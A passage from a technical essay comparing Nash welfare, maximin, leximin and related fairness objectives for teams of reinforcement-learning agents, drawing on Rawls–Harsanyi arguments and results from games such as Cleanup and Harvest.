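This guarantee can be weak, as a version of their worst case shows. Suppose one policy gives agent 1 nothing and three other agents 100 each, while another gives all four agents 1. Under maximin, the team always uses the policy that gives everyone 1. It uses that policy only about a quarter of the time under Nash welfare, so agent 1 gets about 0.25 on average and the others about 75 each.

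Nash welfare also protects a single agent less as the team grows, because small gains to many agents multiply. In a team of 100, cutting one agent's return by 90% raises the product of returns if each of the other 99 gains 2.4%.

### Zeros, negative returns and the added constant

A single zero return makes the product zero, so (0, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 100) have the same score. If a robot with a broken motor can never earn anything, every policy scores zero and the objective can't rank policies by how well the rest of the team does.

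With negative returns, the product can rise as agents do worse. If fines leave two agents with returns of −30 each while a third has 20, the product is 18,000. If more fines push the first two agents down to −40, the product rises to 32,000.

The usual repair, adding a constant to every return, can change which of the three earlier policies has the highest product:

| Constant | A (10, 10, 1) | B (7, 6, 4) | C (5, 5, 5) | Selected policy |
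|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 | 125 | B |
| 1 | 242 | 280 | 216 | B |
| 10 | 4,400 | 3,808 | 3,375 | A |

Agent 3's return falls from 4 to 1 when the team moves from B to A. This is a 75% loss without a constant, a 60% loss with a constant of 1, and a 21% loss with a constant of 10. When the constant *c* is much larger than the returns, the logarithmic form of Nash welfare is approximately:

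$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(c + R_i) \approx n \log c + \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the sum of the returns. A very small constant instead makes the ranking extremely sensitive to returns near zero. An agent's fall from 1 to 0 divides the product by 101 if the constant is 0.01, by 2 if it is 1, and by only 1.1 if it is 10.

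Adding a constant also removes scale invariance. Suppose the designer records agent 3's returns in tens, as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and then adds 1 to every return. The products for A, B and C are then about 133, 78 and 54, so A wins. Without the constant, B would still win.

The fines in Cleanup show how large the constant may need to be. In the earlier example, the team could use two full-time cleaners, for returns of (0, 0, 100, 100, 100), or take turns, for 50 each. Nash welfare is higher for taking turns if the constant is 78 or less, and higher for full-time cleaners if it is 79 or more. But each fine subtracts 50 from its target's return, so an agent that eats nothing and receives two fines ends with −100. The constant must exceed 100 to make the sum of that return and the constant positive, and Nash welfare then ranks full-time cleaners first, as the utilitarian sum does.

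Another difficulty with large teams is that worst-case regret for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of agents, as Mandal and Gan prove. Regret is the total score a learning algorithm loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning how the environment works. Their upper limit on regret for maximin doesn't depend on the number of agents. But they acknowledge that much of the growth for Nash welfare comes from the scale of the product of the agents' returns. If each return can be at most 10, the product can reach 1,000 for three agents and 10 billion for ten. The result therefore doesn't show that good policies take exponentially longer to learn under Nash welfare.

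### Choosing a fallback

Adding a constant of 10 to each agent's return is the same as setting every agent's fallback return at −10. The designer can therefore judge the constant by asking whether −10 is a reasonable baseline for measuring what each agent gains from the team. That baseline seems hard to justify if no agent can earn less than zero.

One option is to use the worst possible result as the baseline. Xu and colleagues subtract the lowest payoff that any player can get in the game, and Moulin notes that zero is the lowest feasible utility in most of the chapter's examples. This treats all agents alike and requires no guess about what would happen without cooperation. It works badly in games with heavy fines, because the lowest possible return may be thousands of points below what the agents normally get, and Nash welfare would then behave almost exactly like the sum.

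Another option is to use what the agents would get if cooperation failed, as Nash did. Stastny and colleagues used such values to score cooperation in their test games. For a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the value was −3 each, the result when both players defect. In the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins and lose points when the other takes a coin of their colour, they used the result when both grab every coin they can. In a variant of that game, they instead assumed that the agents punish each other by blocking all coin collection. Selfish play and mutual punishment can lead to different returns, so a designer has to decide which one counts as failure.

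Fallbacks can also differ between agents, which can favour the stronger ones. Suppose agents 1 and 2 could each earn 4 outside the team and agent 3 could earn nothing. The gains over these fallbacks under A are (6, 6, 1), with a product of 36. The products for B and C are 24 and 5. Nash welfare now selects A, which leaves agent 3 with a return of 1.

This result is easier to defend if the robots belong to different companies that could withdraw them. The owners of robots 1 and 2 would compare any agreement with the 4 they could earn elsewhere. If a single designer owns all three robots, none of them can leave, and what robots 1 and 2 could earn alone seems a poor reason to give robot 3 less. A common fallback is then more appropriate, and it also avoids relying on members' claims about their own fallbacks, which they could overstate to get a larger share.

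Whatever fallback the designer chooses, the rule must exclude policies that leave any agent below it, because two negative gains would again multiply to a positive number. The designer can also check how much the exact fallback matters. In the example with A, B and C, Nash welfare selects B for any common fallback between −2 and about 3.7, so a designer who is confident that the right value lies in that range doesn't need a more precise estimate.

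## The case for maximin

Under Nash welfare, one member of a large team can end up with almost nothing if each of its teammates gains a little. Maximin ranks policies by the smallest return alone, so no gain to the others can make up for that loss. Its best-known defence, from John Rawls's theory of justice, is about whole societies, and only part of it carries over to a team of learning agents.

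### Choosing without knowing one's place

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about the world but not their own class or talents, so none of them can favour a principle because it suits them. Rawls argues that they would protect basic liberties first, and then allow only inequalities that improve the position of the worst off. He calls the second requirement the difference principle, and economists treat it as maximin.

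Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, identifies two steps in the argument for maximin. First, the choice fixes the quality of an entire life, so great caution is reasonable, and looking only at the worst outcome is an extreme form of caution. Second, people behind the veil of ignorance have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, so they can't calculate an average.

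Rawls meant the principle for choosing social institutions, and applied it to "primary goods", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists as rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. A robot's parcel count isn't on the list, and a robot that delivers few parcels has lost nothing comparable to a liberty. The first step is therefore much weaker for most teams.

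Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepts the veil of ignorance but argues against the second step. Like the impartial observer described earlier, a chooser who has an equal chance of being any member and maximises expected utility picks the policy with the highest average. In the earlier table, that is A (10, 10, 1), which averages 7, compared with 5.67 for B (7, 6, 4) and 5 for C (5, 5, 5). Someone who follows maximin instead treats A as if they were sure to become agent 3, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that. By the same rule, a New Yorker would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull, badly paid one at home, because the plane might crash.

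Harsanyi's chooser picks A only if the returns already measure utility. A chooser who is cautious about returns might prefer B or C. Alpha-fairness describes such choosers, with a higher alpha meaning more caution. At alpha = 1, the chooser values returns by their logarithms and picks B. The chooser picks C only when alpha is above about 4.4, and maximin is the limit as alpha goes to infinity.

In a team, a designer can make the equal chances real by shuffling identical agents among the roles before every episode. Each agent then expects the average return, so maximin applied to expected returns also selects A. The disagreement matters when agents can't swap roles, for instance because one robot is slower than the rest.

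Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the fairness standard that don't depend on the decision rule. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, likewise thinks the two men disagreed more about morality than about decision theory. On this reading, Rawls's set-up expresses reciprocity between separate persons, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for the total. That seems right, so the plane example can't settle which aggregate a team should use.

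### Hammond equity and leximin

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond published a defence that involves no veil and no risk. It starts from conflicts between two individuals. Suppose agent *i* is worse off than agent *j* under both of two policies, and all other agents get the same return under both. Hammond equity requires the policy that is better for *i* to rank at least as high, however much *j* loses. In symbols, with $R$ for the returns under one policy and $R'$ for those under the other:

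$$\text{if } R'_i < R_i < R_j < R'_j, \text{ then } R \text{ is at least as good as } R'$$

The theorem combines this condition with Pareto optimality, anonymity and separability. Separability means that agents whose returns stay the same have no influence on the comparison. Leximin is the only ranking that satisfies all four conditions.

A short chain shows why such a ranking must put C above A:

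1. Start from A, (10, 10, 1), and compare it with (4, 10, 2). Agent 3 gains 1, agent 1 loses 6 and agent 3 is still the worse off of the two, so (4, 10, 2) is at least as good.
2. Compare (4, 10, 2) with (4, 4, 3). Agent 3 gains another 1 and agent 2 loses 6, so (4, 4, 3) is at least as good.
3. C gives every agent more than (4, 4, 3), so C is better by Pareto optimality.

The ranking has to cover the returns in the middle of the chain, even if the team can't achieve them. Tungodden's *Hammond Equity* derives leximin from a much weaker condition on two-person conflicts and shows that the separability built into Hammond's version isn't essential.

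A critic of maximin will object to Hammond equity itself, because it ignores the size of gains and losses. A milder condition requires only that the score not fall when a fixed amount moves from a better-off agent to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Leximin and Nash welfare both satisfy this condition, but only leximin allows any loss to the better-off agent, however small the worse-off agent's gain, as long as their positions don't reverse.

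Maximin ignores amounts, which has a practical advantage, since the designer only has to know who is worse off. Replacing every agent's expected return with its square root or logarithm leaves the leximin ranking unchanged, so a designer who suspects that a tenth apple matters less than the first doesn't have to find out how much less. Even Harsanyi counts this as an important advantage of maximin in applied work such as the study of income tax. The returns still need a common scale, which Nash welfare doesn't require.

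The theorem leads to leximin because plain maximin fails the Pareto condition. Maximin ranks (5, 5, 5) and (9, 9, 5) equally, so a team trained on it could forgo 8 points that two members could have gained without making the third worse off. The problem is worst when one member can't be helped at all. In the earlier example of the robot with a broken motor, maximin and the product both score every policy the same, while leximin still ranks policies by how well the working robots do.

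When a team can mix policies, a designer can find the leximin policy in stages. The designer first makes the smallest return as large as possible, then fixes the returns of the agents that can't rise further without pushing another agent below that level. The designer repeats both steps for the remaining returns until every return is fixed. Stastny and colleagues repair maximin more simply, by applying it only to Pareto-optimal outcomes. In one of their games, two players can coordinate on (4, 1) or (2, 2). Maximizing the sum selects (4, 1), and maximizing the minimum selects (2, 2). A coin flip between the two gives average returns of (3, 1.5), which have the highest product.

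### Equal gains in bargaining

The egalitarian solution, which Ehud Kalai analysed in 1977, is bargaining theory's version of maximin. It gives each side the same gain over its fallback and makes that gain as large as possible. It lacks the scale invariance of Nash's solution, but it guarantees that better options never make anyone worse off. In the earlier example, upgrading agent 1 lowered agent 2's return under Nash's solution. Under the egalitarian solution, the same upgrade raises both agents' returns from 75 to about 77.

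Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives the same result there, but it differs from the egalitarian solution when one side has far more to gain. The two robots that share a machine, for example, could earn 1,000 and 1 with sole use of it. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would give each robot half of its own maximum, 500 and 0.5, while the egalitarian solution would give both just under 1.

Agents with equal returns can have unequal gains if their fallbacks differ, so maximin's choice can depend on which of the two it is applied to. Suppose again that agents 1 and 2 could each earn 4 outside the team and agent 3 could earn nothing. The smallest gain over these fallbacks is 1 under A, 2 under B and 1 under C, so maximin applied to gains selects B. Applied to returns, it selected C. Nash welfare with the same fallbacks selected A.

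### A floor for every member

The most direct argument for using maximin in a team is that it guarantees every member at least the highest minimum that any available policy achieves. No other rule can guarantee every member more. Unlike the protection from Nash welfare, this guarantee doesn't weaken as the team grows.

If the team could divide its returns equally, *v* is at least as large as the equal share, so no member can complain that equal division would have been better for it. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses a later defence by Rawls that works this way, based on reciprocity and using equal division of income and wealth as the benchmark. In the team's case, C is the equal division. Agent 3 gets one point less than the equal share under B and four points less under A. The argument doesn't require equality, since maximin would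 choose (20, 9, 6) over (5, 5, 5).

Rawls denies that a larger sum of advantages for many can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. In the game Cleanup, where apples grow only if agents clean a river, maximin likewise rules out having some agents clean full-time and eat nothing when the agents could take turns.

Rawls connected the difference principle with Kant's demand that people treat one another as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi replied that using someone as a means involves using their body or abilities for other people's benefit, which is different from refusing them a scarce resource. By that distinction, the Kantian argument fits the cleaners well, because they work all episode for apples that others eat. It fits the earlier loading bay less well, because robots 3 and 4 only have to wait and do nothing for robots 1 and 2. In either case, the argument has moral weight only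 if the returns stand for somebody's interests, such as those of the robots' owners or customers.

### The member who can barely be helped

Suppose the team can choose only between A, with returns (10, 10, 1), and a policy D with returns (2, 2, 1.1). Maximin selects D because its lowest return is 1.1, while A's is 1. The sum is higher for A (21 against 5.1), and so is the product (100 against 4.4). Under D, agents 1 and 2 together get 16 points less than under A, and agent 3 gets 0.1 more.

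Leximin also selects D, and so must anyone who accepts Hammond's conditions, because a chain like the one above leads from A to D. Arrow illustrates the problem with a medical procedure that keeps a few people barely alive but costs so much that it reduces everyone else to poverty. Harsanyi imagines two patients with pneumonia and a single dose of antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the second patient gets the dose because that patient is worse off.

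One of Rawls's two replies was that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meaning that it applies to the structure of a society, not to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that a health service faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked how many people had to be involved before moral principles were supposed to change. A team objective is hard to classify as macro or micro. Like an institution, it sets the terms of cooperation for every episode, but it may govern only three robots.

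The other reply was that such cases won't arise in practice, because in a real society the worst off gain when the better off do. Rawls called this close-knittedness. Arrow thought it plainly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on the rich at the same time. If it were true, the choice between maximin and the sum would matter little, because both would recommend the same policies.

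A designer can often check whether a team is close-knit by comparing a few policies. A team with full-time cleaners in Cleanup is not close-knit, because the eaters' extra apples bring the cleaners nothing. A team that includes one robot with a failing battery may well face a choice like the one between A and D. It would be hard to defend D in that case with an argument about liberties and life prospects.

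Adjusting alpha in the alpha-fairness objective doesn't help much. D beats A once alpha exceeds about 4.0, while C becomes the best of the original three policies only above about 4.4. Any alpha high enough to select C in the first choice therefore also selects D in the second.

### Larger weights for smaller returns

Generalised Gini rules can separate the two choices. They sort the returns from smallest to largest and give smaller returns weights at least as large as those on bigger ones. With $R_{(1)}$ for the smallest return:

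$$W_{\text{Gini}} = w_1 R_{(1)} + w_2 R_{(2)} + \dots + w_n R_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 \geq w_2 \geq \dots \geq w_n \geq 0$$

With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, policy B scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.9. The table gives the scores under several sets of weights, from the plain average to maximin.

| Weights (smallest, middle, largest) | A (10, 10, 1) | B (7, 6, 4) | C (5, 5, 5) | D (2, 2, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
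| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | **7** | 5.67 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | **5.5** | 5.2 | 5 | 1.55 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | **5** | 1.46 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | **5** | 1.1 |

The third row selects C from the original three policies and still ranks A above D, by 4.6 to 1.46. It does both because a point for the worst-off agent counts for more than a point for another agent, but only by a fixed ratio. The fixed ratio also means that no agent is guaranteed a minimum. The same weights rank (13, 13, 0) above C, by 5.2 to 5, although agent 3 gets nothing.

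The name comes from the Gini index. For three agents, weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 give the average return multiplied by one minus the index. Policies A, B and C all happen to score 5 under these weights, so a small change in the weights decides which policy scores highest.

In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues object that any such score hides which agents are falling behind. They maximise the total return while limiting how far agents' results fall outside a band around the average. The hard case remains, because a strict limit with a band of 50% either side of the average would force the team to choose D. Agent 3 falls outside the band under A, where the average is 7, while all three agents fall inside it under D.

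### Regularised maximin in a factory

In their review of earlier research, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2014 paper as an early attempt to build fairness into the objective of a multi-agent system. Zhang and Shah, in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, add a small multiple of the average to the minimum:

$$V = \min_i R_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is positive and usually tiny. A change that helps one agent and hurts nobody can't lower the first term and must raise the second, so the best policy is always Pareto-optimal. Unlike leximin, the rule breaks ties by the total, so it prefers (5, 5, 9) to (5, 6, 6), while leximin prefers (5, 6, 6).

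Zhang and Shah mention that some applications may need a larger $\varepsilon$. The rule is a generalised Gini rule with one large weight and equal small ones, and it handles the hard case in the same way. With any $\varepsilon$ between about 0.02 and 1.5, it selects C from the original three policies and prefers A to D.

They studied planning by a central controller that already knows how the environment works, and gave two methods for finding the best policy. The first is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Its variables are the discounted frequencies with which the team takes each joint action in each state. Every agent's return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the program can maximise a number *z* plus the small average term, with the constraint that *z* is no larger than any agent's return.

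The second method treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a joint policy and an opponent picks the agent whose return will count. The algorithm starts with a few policies and agents, solves this small game, and then looks for a better reply for each side. The policy player's reply is found by maximising a weighted sum of returns, which is an ordinary single-reward problem. The algorithm adds any better replies to the game and repeats until neither side can improve.

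Zhang and Shah tested the rule on a simulated assembly line. Each work cell was an agent whose reward was the number of part-finished products it processed, and neighbouring cells could pass resources to each other. With four cells and 20 units of resource, the expected returns were:

| Cell | No transfers | Sum | Regularised maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180.41 | 117.44 | 250.59 |
| 2 | 198.45 | 184.20 | 250.59 |
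| 3 | 216.49 | 290.69 | 250.59 |
| 4 | 234.53 | 444.08 | 250.59 |
| Total | 829.88 | 1,036.41 | 1,002.36 |

Compared with maximising the sum, the fair policy more than doubled the worst cell's return and lowered the total by only 3.3%. The earlier table gives a worst-case loss of 36% for four agents under maximin. Every cell also did better than it would have with no transfers, whereas maximising the sum left cells 1 and 2 worse off. The cells' returns were exactly equal because the controller randomised between policies.

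With five cells and 10 units of resource, the game method took 49 seconds, while the linear program took 90 minutes. The game method was faster partly because it approximates the solution, which lowered the worst-off cell's return by about 7% in that problem.

An assembly line is a favourable test for maximin because the slowest cell largely determines how much the whole line produces. Even an owner indifferent to fairness would want to raise the minimum. The controller also had an exact model of the factory, so the experiment does not show whether separate agents could learn such a policy from their own experience. Training on the worst-off agent can be unstable in that setting.

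## How trained teams treat their members under each rule

Two claims need evidence from teams whose agents learn by trial and error. The first is that training on the sum sacrifices individual agents, and the second is that protecting those agents lowers the team's output.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small games such as Cleanup, and early experiments didn't test either claim. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for influencing one another's actions in Cleanup and Harvest. They plotted the team's total reward and treated it as a clear sign of how well the agents had learned to cooperate. They also noted that even exploited agents in these games earn more than they would if more of their teammates free-rode. A cleaner can therefore gain from cooperation and still earn far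 less than its teammates. Measuring that gap requires each agent's returns.

### Who cleans and who eats

Kim and Sycara trained four agents on the average of their returns, which is equivalent to the sum. They ran the training with four random seeds. In their version of Cleanup, where starting positions are fixed, one of the agents that started near the orchard came to monopolise the apples, while one that started near the waste mostly cleaned. The Gini index was 0.558. It would be 0.5 if two of the four agents shared all the apples equally, and 0.75 if one agent took everything.

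Harvest has no cleaning job, and the same training gave a much lower index there, 0.182. The two agents that started near the apples still earned more than the two that started farther away. They had learned to leave enough apples for regrowth, but not to make up for their teammates' worse starting positions.

One possible remedy is to stop agents from settling into fixed roles. Kim and Sycara cite a 2022 method by Grupen, Selman and Lee that makes the agents' policies permutation-equivariant, so two agents that swapped situations would also swap behaviour. No agent can then become the cleaner merely because of its label. But this wouldn't help much when the starting positions are fixed, because agents that start near the waste could still do most of the cleaning.

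Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found a starker split among five agents in Cleanup. They trained each agent on its own reward plus a term that depends on how the others are doing, so the agents had no common team objective. In the version closest to the sum, this term grows with the others' average recent reward, and the agents see those rewards directly. They tuned each type of learner on three seeds, then trained it from scratch on eight new ones for 5 million steps each.

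This benevolent version produced the most apples, 1,530 per episode. The richest agent ate a third of them and cleaned almost nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing throughout training.

In an inequity-averse version, agents lose reward for being ahead of or behind their teammates, and each agent estimates how the others are doing by applying a model of its own reward to their behavior. Every agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The sum of returns was about 12% lower than in the benevolent version, but Nash welfare, reported as a geometric mean, was 270 instead of 70. A designer choosing between the two trained teams would pick the benevolent one by the sum, but the inequity-averse one by Nash welfare or the smallest return.

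Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to every return before taking the geometric mean and subtract it afterwards, and the figure of 70 depends on this constant. With a constant of 0.01, the benevolent team would score about 28, and with no constant it would score zero. The inequity-averse team scores higher than the benevolent team in all three cases.

The total and Nash welfare also conflicted in the study's version of Harvest, which has seven agents. Learners that saw one another's true rewards produced the most, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent, and Nash welfare was lower than for selfish learners. A control that ignored the other agents had the highest Nash welfare in this game, so a division can become more even without concern for teammates.

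The cleaner with the lowest return in Cleanup gets zero, the same as if nobody cleaned. In Escape Room, another game in the study, maximising the total can leave some agents with less than they would get if the team did nothing. At least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same step to open a door. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever and gains 10 for reaching the open door. The highest possible total is 17, from returns of (10, 10, −1, −1, −1), while each agent gets 0 if the team does nothing. If the roles are fixed, maximin ranks doing nothing higher, because 0 is more than −1. Nash welfare with a fallback of 0 would exclude the escape.

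Selfish learners never learned to pull the lever. Several of the other learners reached the optimum of 17, but in every team that escaped, the same agents took the loss in every episode. A modification that spread that loss over many episodes reached only about a quarter of the optimum.

### Lopsided roles among selfish agents

Selfish agents can also fall into lopsided roles, so these results don't establish that summing causes them. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in Cleanup for 50,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with ten runs for each method. To make the game harder, they had the cleaning beam fail half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode, and as a free-rider otherwise.

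The table converts their total reward per step into a total per episode. Their equality measure is 1 minus a Gini index scaled to equal 1 when one agent gets everything, whatever the team's size.

| Training signal | Total reward | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both rewards | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
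| Altruism combined with fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

In all ten runs, the selfish pair split into one cleaner and one free-rider, as did the pair trained on the average. Both kinds of pair did the same in ten more runs with a reliable beam. A designer can't avoid this split by dropping the team objective.

Training on the average made the split more extreme. With two agents, an equality of 0.06 means that the poorer one gets about 3% of the total, or roughly 5 of the 180 points. When both agents were selfish, the poorer one got about 17%, or 20 of 120. A likely reason is that a selfish agent benefits from cleaning only if it eats some of the apples that grow as a result. An agent trained on the average gets the same reward whoever eats them, so it can spend all its time cleaning and eat none.

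Kim and Sycara's selfish agents also had a high Gini index in Cleanup, 0.522 compared with 0.558 for the average. This comparison is weaker evidence because the selfish agents failed to learn the game and had few apples to divide.

Agents also don't necessarily end up in the roles that would raise the total most. Mohamed and colleagues ran a version of Cleanup in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The sum of returns would be higher if those two ate more apples and the others did more cleaning. None of the learners found this arrangement. The two agents ate about as many apples as the others and ended up with about twice the others' return.

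### Why fairer training can produce a larger total

The pair trained on altruism and fairness earned 72% more than the pair trained on the average, even though the average ranks policies by their total.

The gap was even wider when Xu and colleagues, in the paper on altruism, trained teams of seven agents in Cleanup. The team trained on Nash welfare ate about 120 apples per episode and divided them fairly evenly. The team trained on the sum ate about 40. Only two of its agents learned to harvest, while the other five cleaned or did nothing. Its Gini index was near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

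The result shows that a total of at least 120 was possible, so the team trained on the sum had stopped far short of its own optimum. It reached only 40 because the agents never found the better policy, not because the sum ranked 40 above 120.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration. Under the sum, an agent gets a reward whenever a teammate eats, whatever the agent itself is doing. An idle agent therefore sees little connection between its actions and its reward, and has little reason to try anything else. Under Nash welfare, the team objective rises a great deal when an agent with almost no apples gets a few, which encourages that agent to learn to harvest.

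They also tested how much weight each agent should put on its teammates. If $R_i$ is agent *i*'s expected return, each agent maximises:

$$J_i = \log R_i + a \sum_{j \neq i} \log R_j$$

All the agents maximise Nash welfare when *a* is 1, and each maximises only its own reward when *a* is 0. With the more stable of the two algorithms tested, the team ate the most apples at *a* = 0.7 and the fewest at *a* = 1. It also ate fewer at 0.2, where the agents had less reason to clean. The Gini index stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every setting. A fully shared objective can therefore be hard to learn from even when the aggregate is fair.

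Wei and colleagues also found that when agents put almost no weight on their own returns, equality fell sharply and one agent again did most of the cleaning. Agents seem to learn fairer roles when they put some weight on their own returns.

Kim and Sycara's method uses this idea without training on a welfare aggregate. Each agent calculates two gradients for its policy, one in the direction that raises its own return fastest and one in the direction that raises the team's average return fastest. If the two don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted mix of them, which in Cleanup puts 70% of the weight on the team's average.

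The gradients conflict when a step along one would lower the other objective. An agent with a below-average return then follows its own gradient, after removing the part that would lower the average:

$$\tilde{g}_{\text{own}} = g_{\text{own}} - \frac{g_{\text{own}} \cdot g_{\text{avg}}}{\lVert g_{\text{avg}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{avg}}$$

Suppose an agent's policy has two adjustable numbers, and its own gradient is (2, −1) while the gradient for the average is (0, 1). Following its own gradient would lower the average, so the agent removes the conflicting part, which leaves (2, 0). It then changes only the first number, which raises its own return and, for a small step, leaves the average unchanged. An agent with an above-average return instead follows the gradient for the average, after removing the part that would lower its own return.

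In Cleanup, this method reached a mean return similar to that of agents trained on the average, and cut the Gini index from 0.558 to 0.223. The worst-off agent also did better than under any of the six alternatives. But the weighted mix without the rule for conflicts already lowered the index to 0.266, so most of the improvement in equality came from including each agent's own return in its training objective.

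In Harvest, the method achieved a higher mean return than even training on the average, and the index fell from 0.182 to 0.093. Kim and Sycara prove that each agent's return converges to the team average, but their proof assumes that conflicts keep recurring, which they say may not happen in practice.

These results are weaker evidence against the sum if its agents were poorly trained. Xu and colleagues trained for only 300,000 steps, a seventeenth as long as Mohamed and colleagues trained their agents in Cleanup. Episodes lasted 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000, and the main text doesn't give the number of repeated runs. Apples also grew back so quickly that seven agents put little pressure on the supply. Xu and colleagues suggest testing the sum with stronger algorithms, though the fair objectives also did better in their trust-region experiments.

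Short training can't explain the result for pairs, since Wei and colleagues trained for about 50 million steps and saw the same failure in all ten runs. But they tuned two extra settings for their own method and used an older learning algorithm throughout. The benevolent agents that Mohamed and colleagues tuned and trained had a higher total than the inequity-averse ones. A fair objective may therefore help most when the agents would otherwise learn poorly.

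### When protecting members costs output

Mohamed and colleagues tuned both types of learner and tested them on new seeds, so the 12% loss in their experiment is probably a better guide to the effect of equal sharing in Cleanup than the gains in the other studies. But that figure applies to agents that can see the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window around itself, the inequity-averse team collapsed. Its agents judge teammates partly by their expected future earnings, and with a limited view they reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

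Inequity aversion also failed when agents saw one another's true rewards. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. With a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating altogether.

In Harvest, agents that disliked being behind had a reason to fine those ahead of them. The team's total return fell to −1,935. Each fine reduces the two agents' combined return by 51, so a total that low requires at least 38 fines per episode.

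A penalty on inequality can reward an agent for reducing a better-off teammate's return, even if nobody gains. A reduction that benefits nobody always lowers Nash welfare when all returns are positive, and it can never raise the maximin score. Losses under an inequality penalty are therefore not evidence against either rule.

In some games, fairness means giving up much of the team's total reward under any rule. Kim and Sycara built one by changing the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a green agent each earn 1 for any coin they collect, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. In the changed version, 15 out of every 16 coins are green.

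The total is highest when each agent collects only its own colour, which leaves the red agent with very little. If the red agent takes a green coin, it gains 1, but the green agent loses 2 and also misses the 1 it would have earned. Let *x* be the share of green coins that the green agent leaves for the red one. If the agents collect every coin, their average returns per coin are:

$$R_{\text{green}} = \tfrac{15}{16}(1 - 3x), \qquad R_{\text{red}} = \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{15}{16}x$$

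Each rule then selects a different share:

| Rule | Green coins left for red | Green agent | Red agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Nash welfare | 13% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Maximin | 23% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Nash welfare lowers the total by a quarter and maximin by 44%. Better training can't prevent these reductions, because they come from the rewards themselves.

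Agents trained on the average had a Gini index of 0.474, close to the first row's prediction of about 0.44. Selfish training gave 0.509, but with the red agent ahead. Two agents with non-negative returns can't have an index above 0.5, so an agent's return must have been negative in at least some runs. Kim and Sycara suggest that the green agent's frequent losses slowed its learning. Their method gave the two agents almost identical returns, with an index of 0.010.

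How much reward a team loses by protecting its members therefore depends heavily on the game. In Cleanup, a cleaner can become a harvester while a teammate takes over the cleaning, so the team can share the work with little loss. In the changed Coin Game, the green agent loses three times as much from each coin it gives up as the red agent gains.

### How close the experiments come to maximin

None of these experiments trained a team on maximin, so none compares all three rules directly. Kim and Sycara report the smallest individual return but don't train agents to maximise it. In their paper on altruism, Xu and colleagues compare only Nash welfare and the sum.

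The combination of altruism and fairness that Wei and colleagues tested comes closest to a three-way comparison. For positive returns, agent *i* maximises:

$$u_i = \left(\sum_j w_{ij} R_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1, and the exponent $\rho$ corresponds to 1 minus the alpha of alpha-fairness. As $\rho$ decreases from 1, the formula therefore changes from a weighted sum to weighted Nash welfare and then approaches maximin.

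In the Cleanup experiments, each agent weighted its own return by 0.3 and its partner's by 0.7, so the two agents had different objectives. The results in the table used $\rho = 0.2$ (an alpha of 0.8), which is close to Nash welfare.

Wei and colleagues then kept the weights fixed and lowered $\rho$ from 1 to −0.2, with ten runs per setting. The agents' returns and their shares of the cleaning became more equal, while the total amount of cleaning barely changed. Because the algorithm also stayed the same, this is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of rule affects how agents treat each other.

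In Harvest, five agents were trained with values of $\rho$ down to −10. Each agent gives itself a weight of 0.3. If it splits the remaining 0.7 equally among its four teammates, its utility at $\rho = -10$ can be at most 19% above the smallest return in the team. This is close to maximin, even though each agent still weights itself more heavily than any one teammate.

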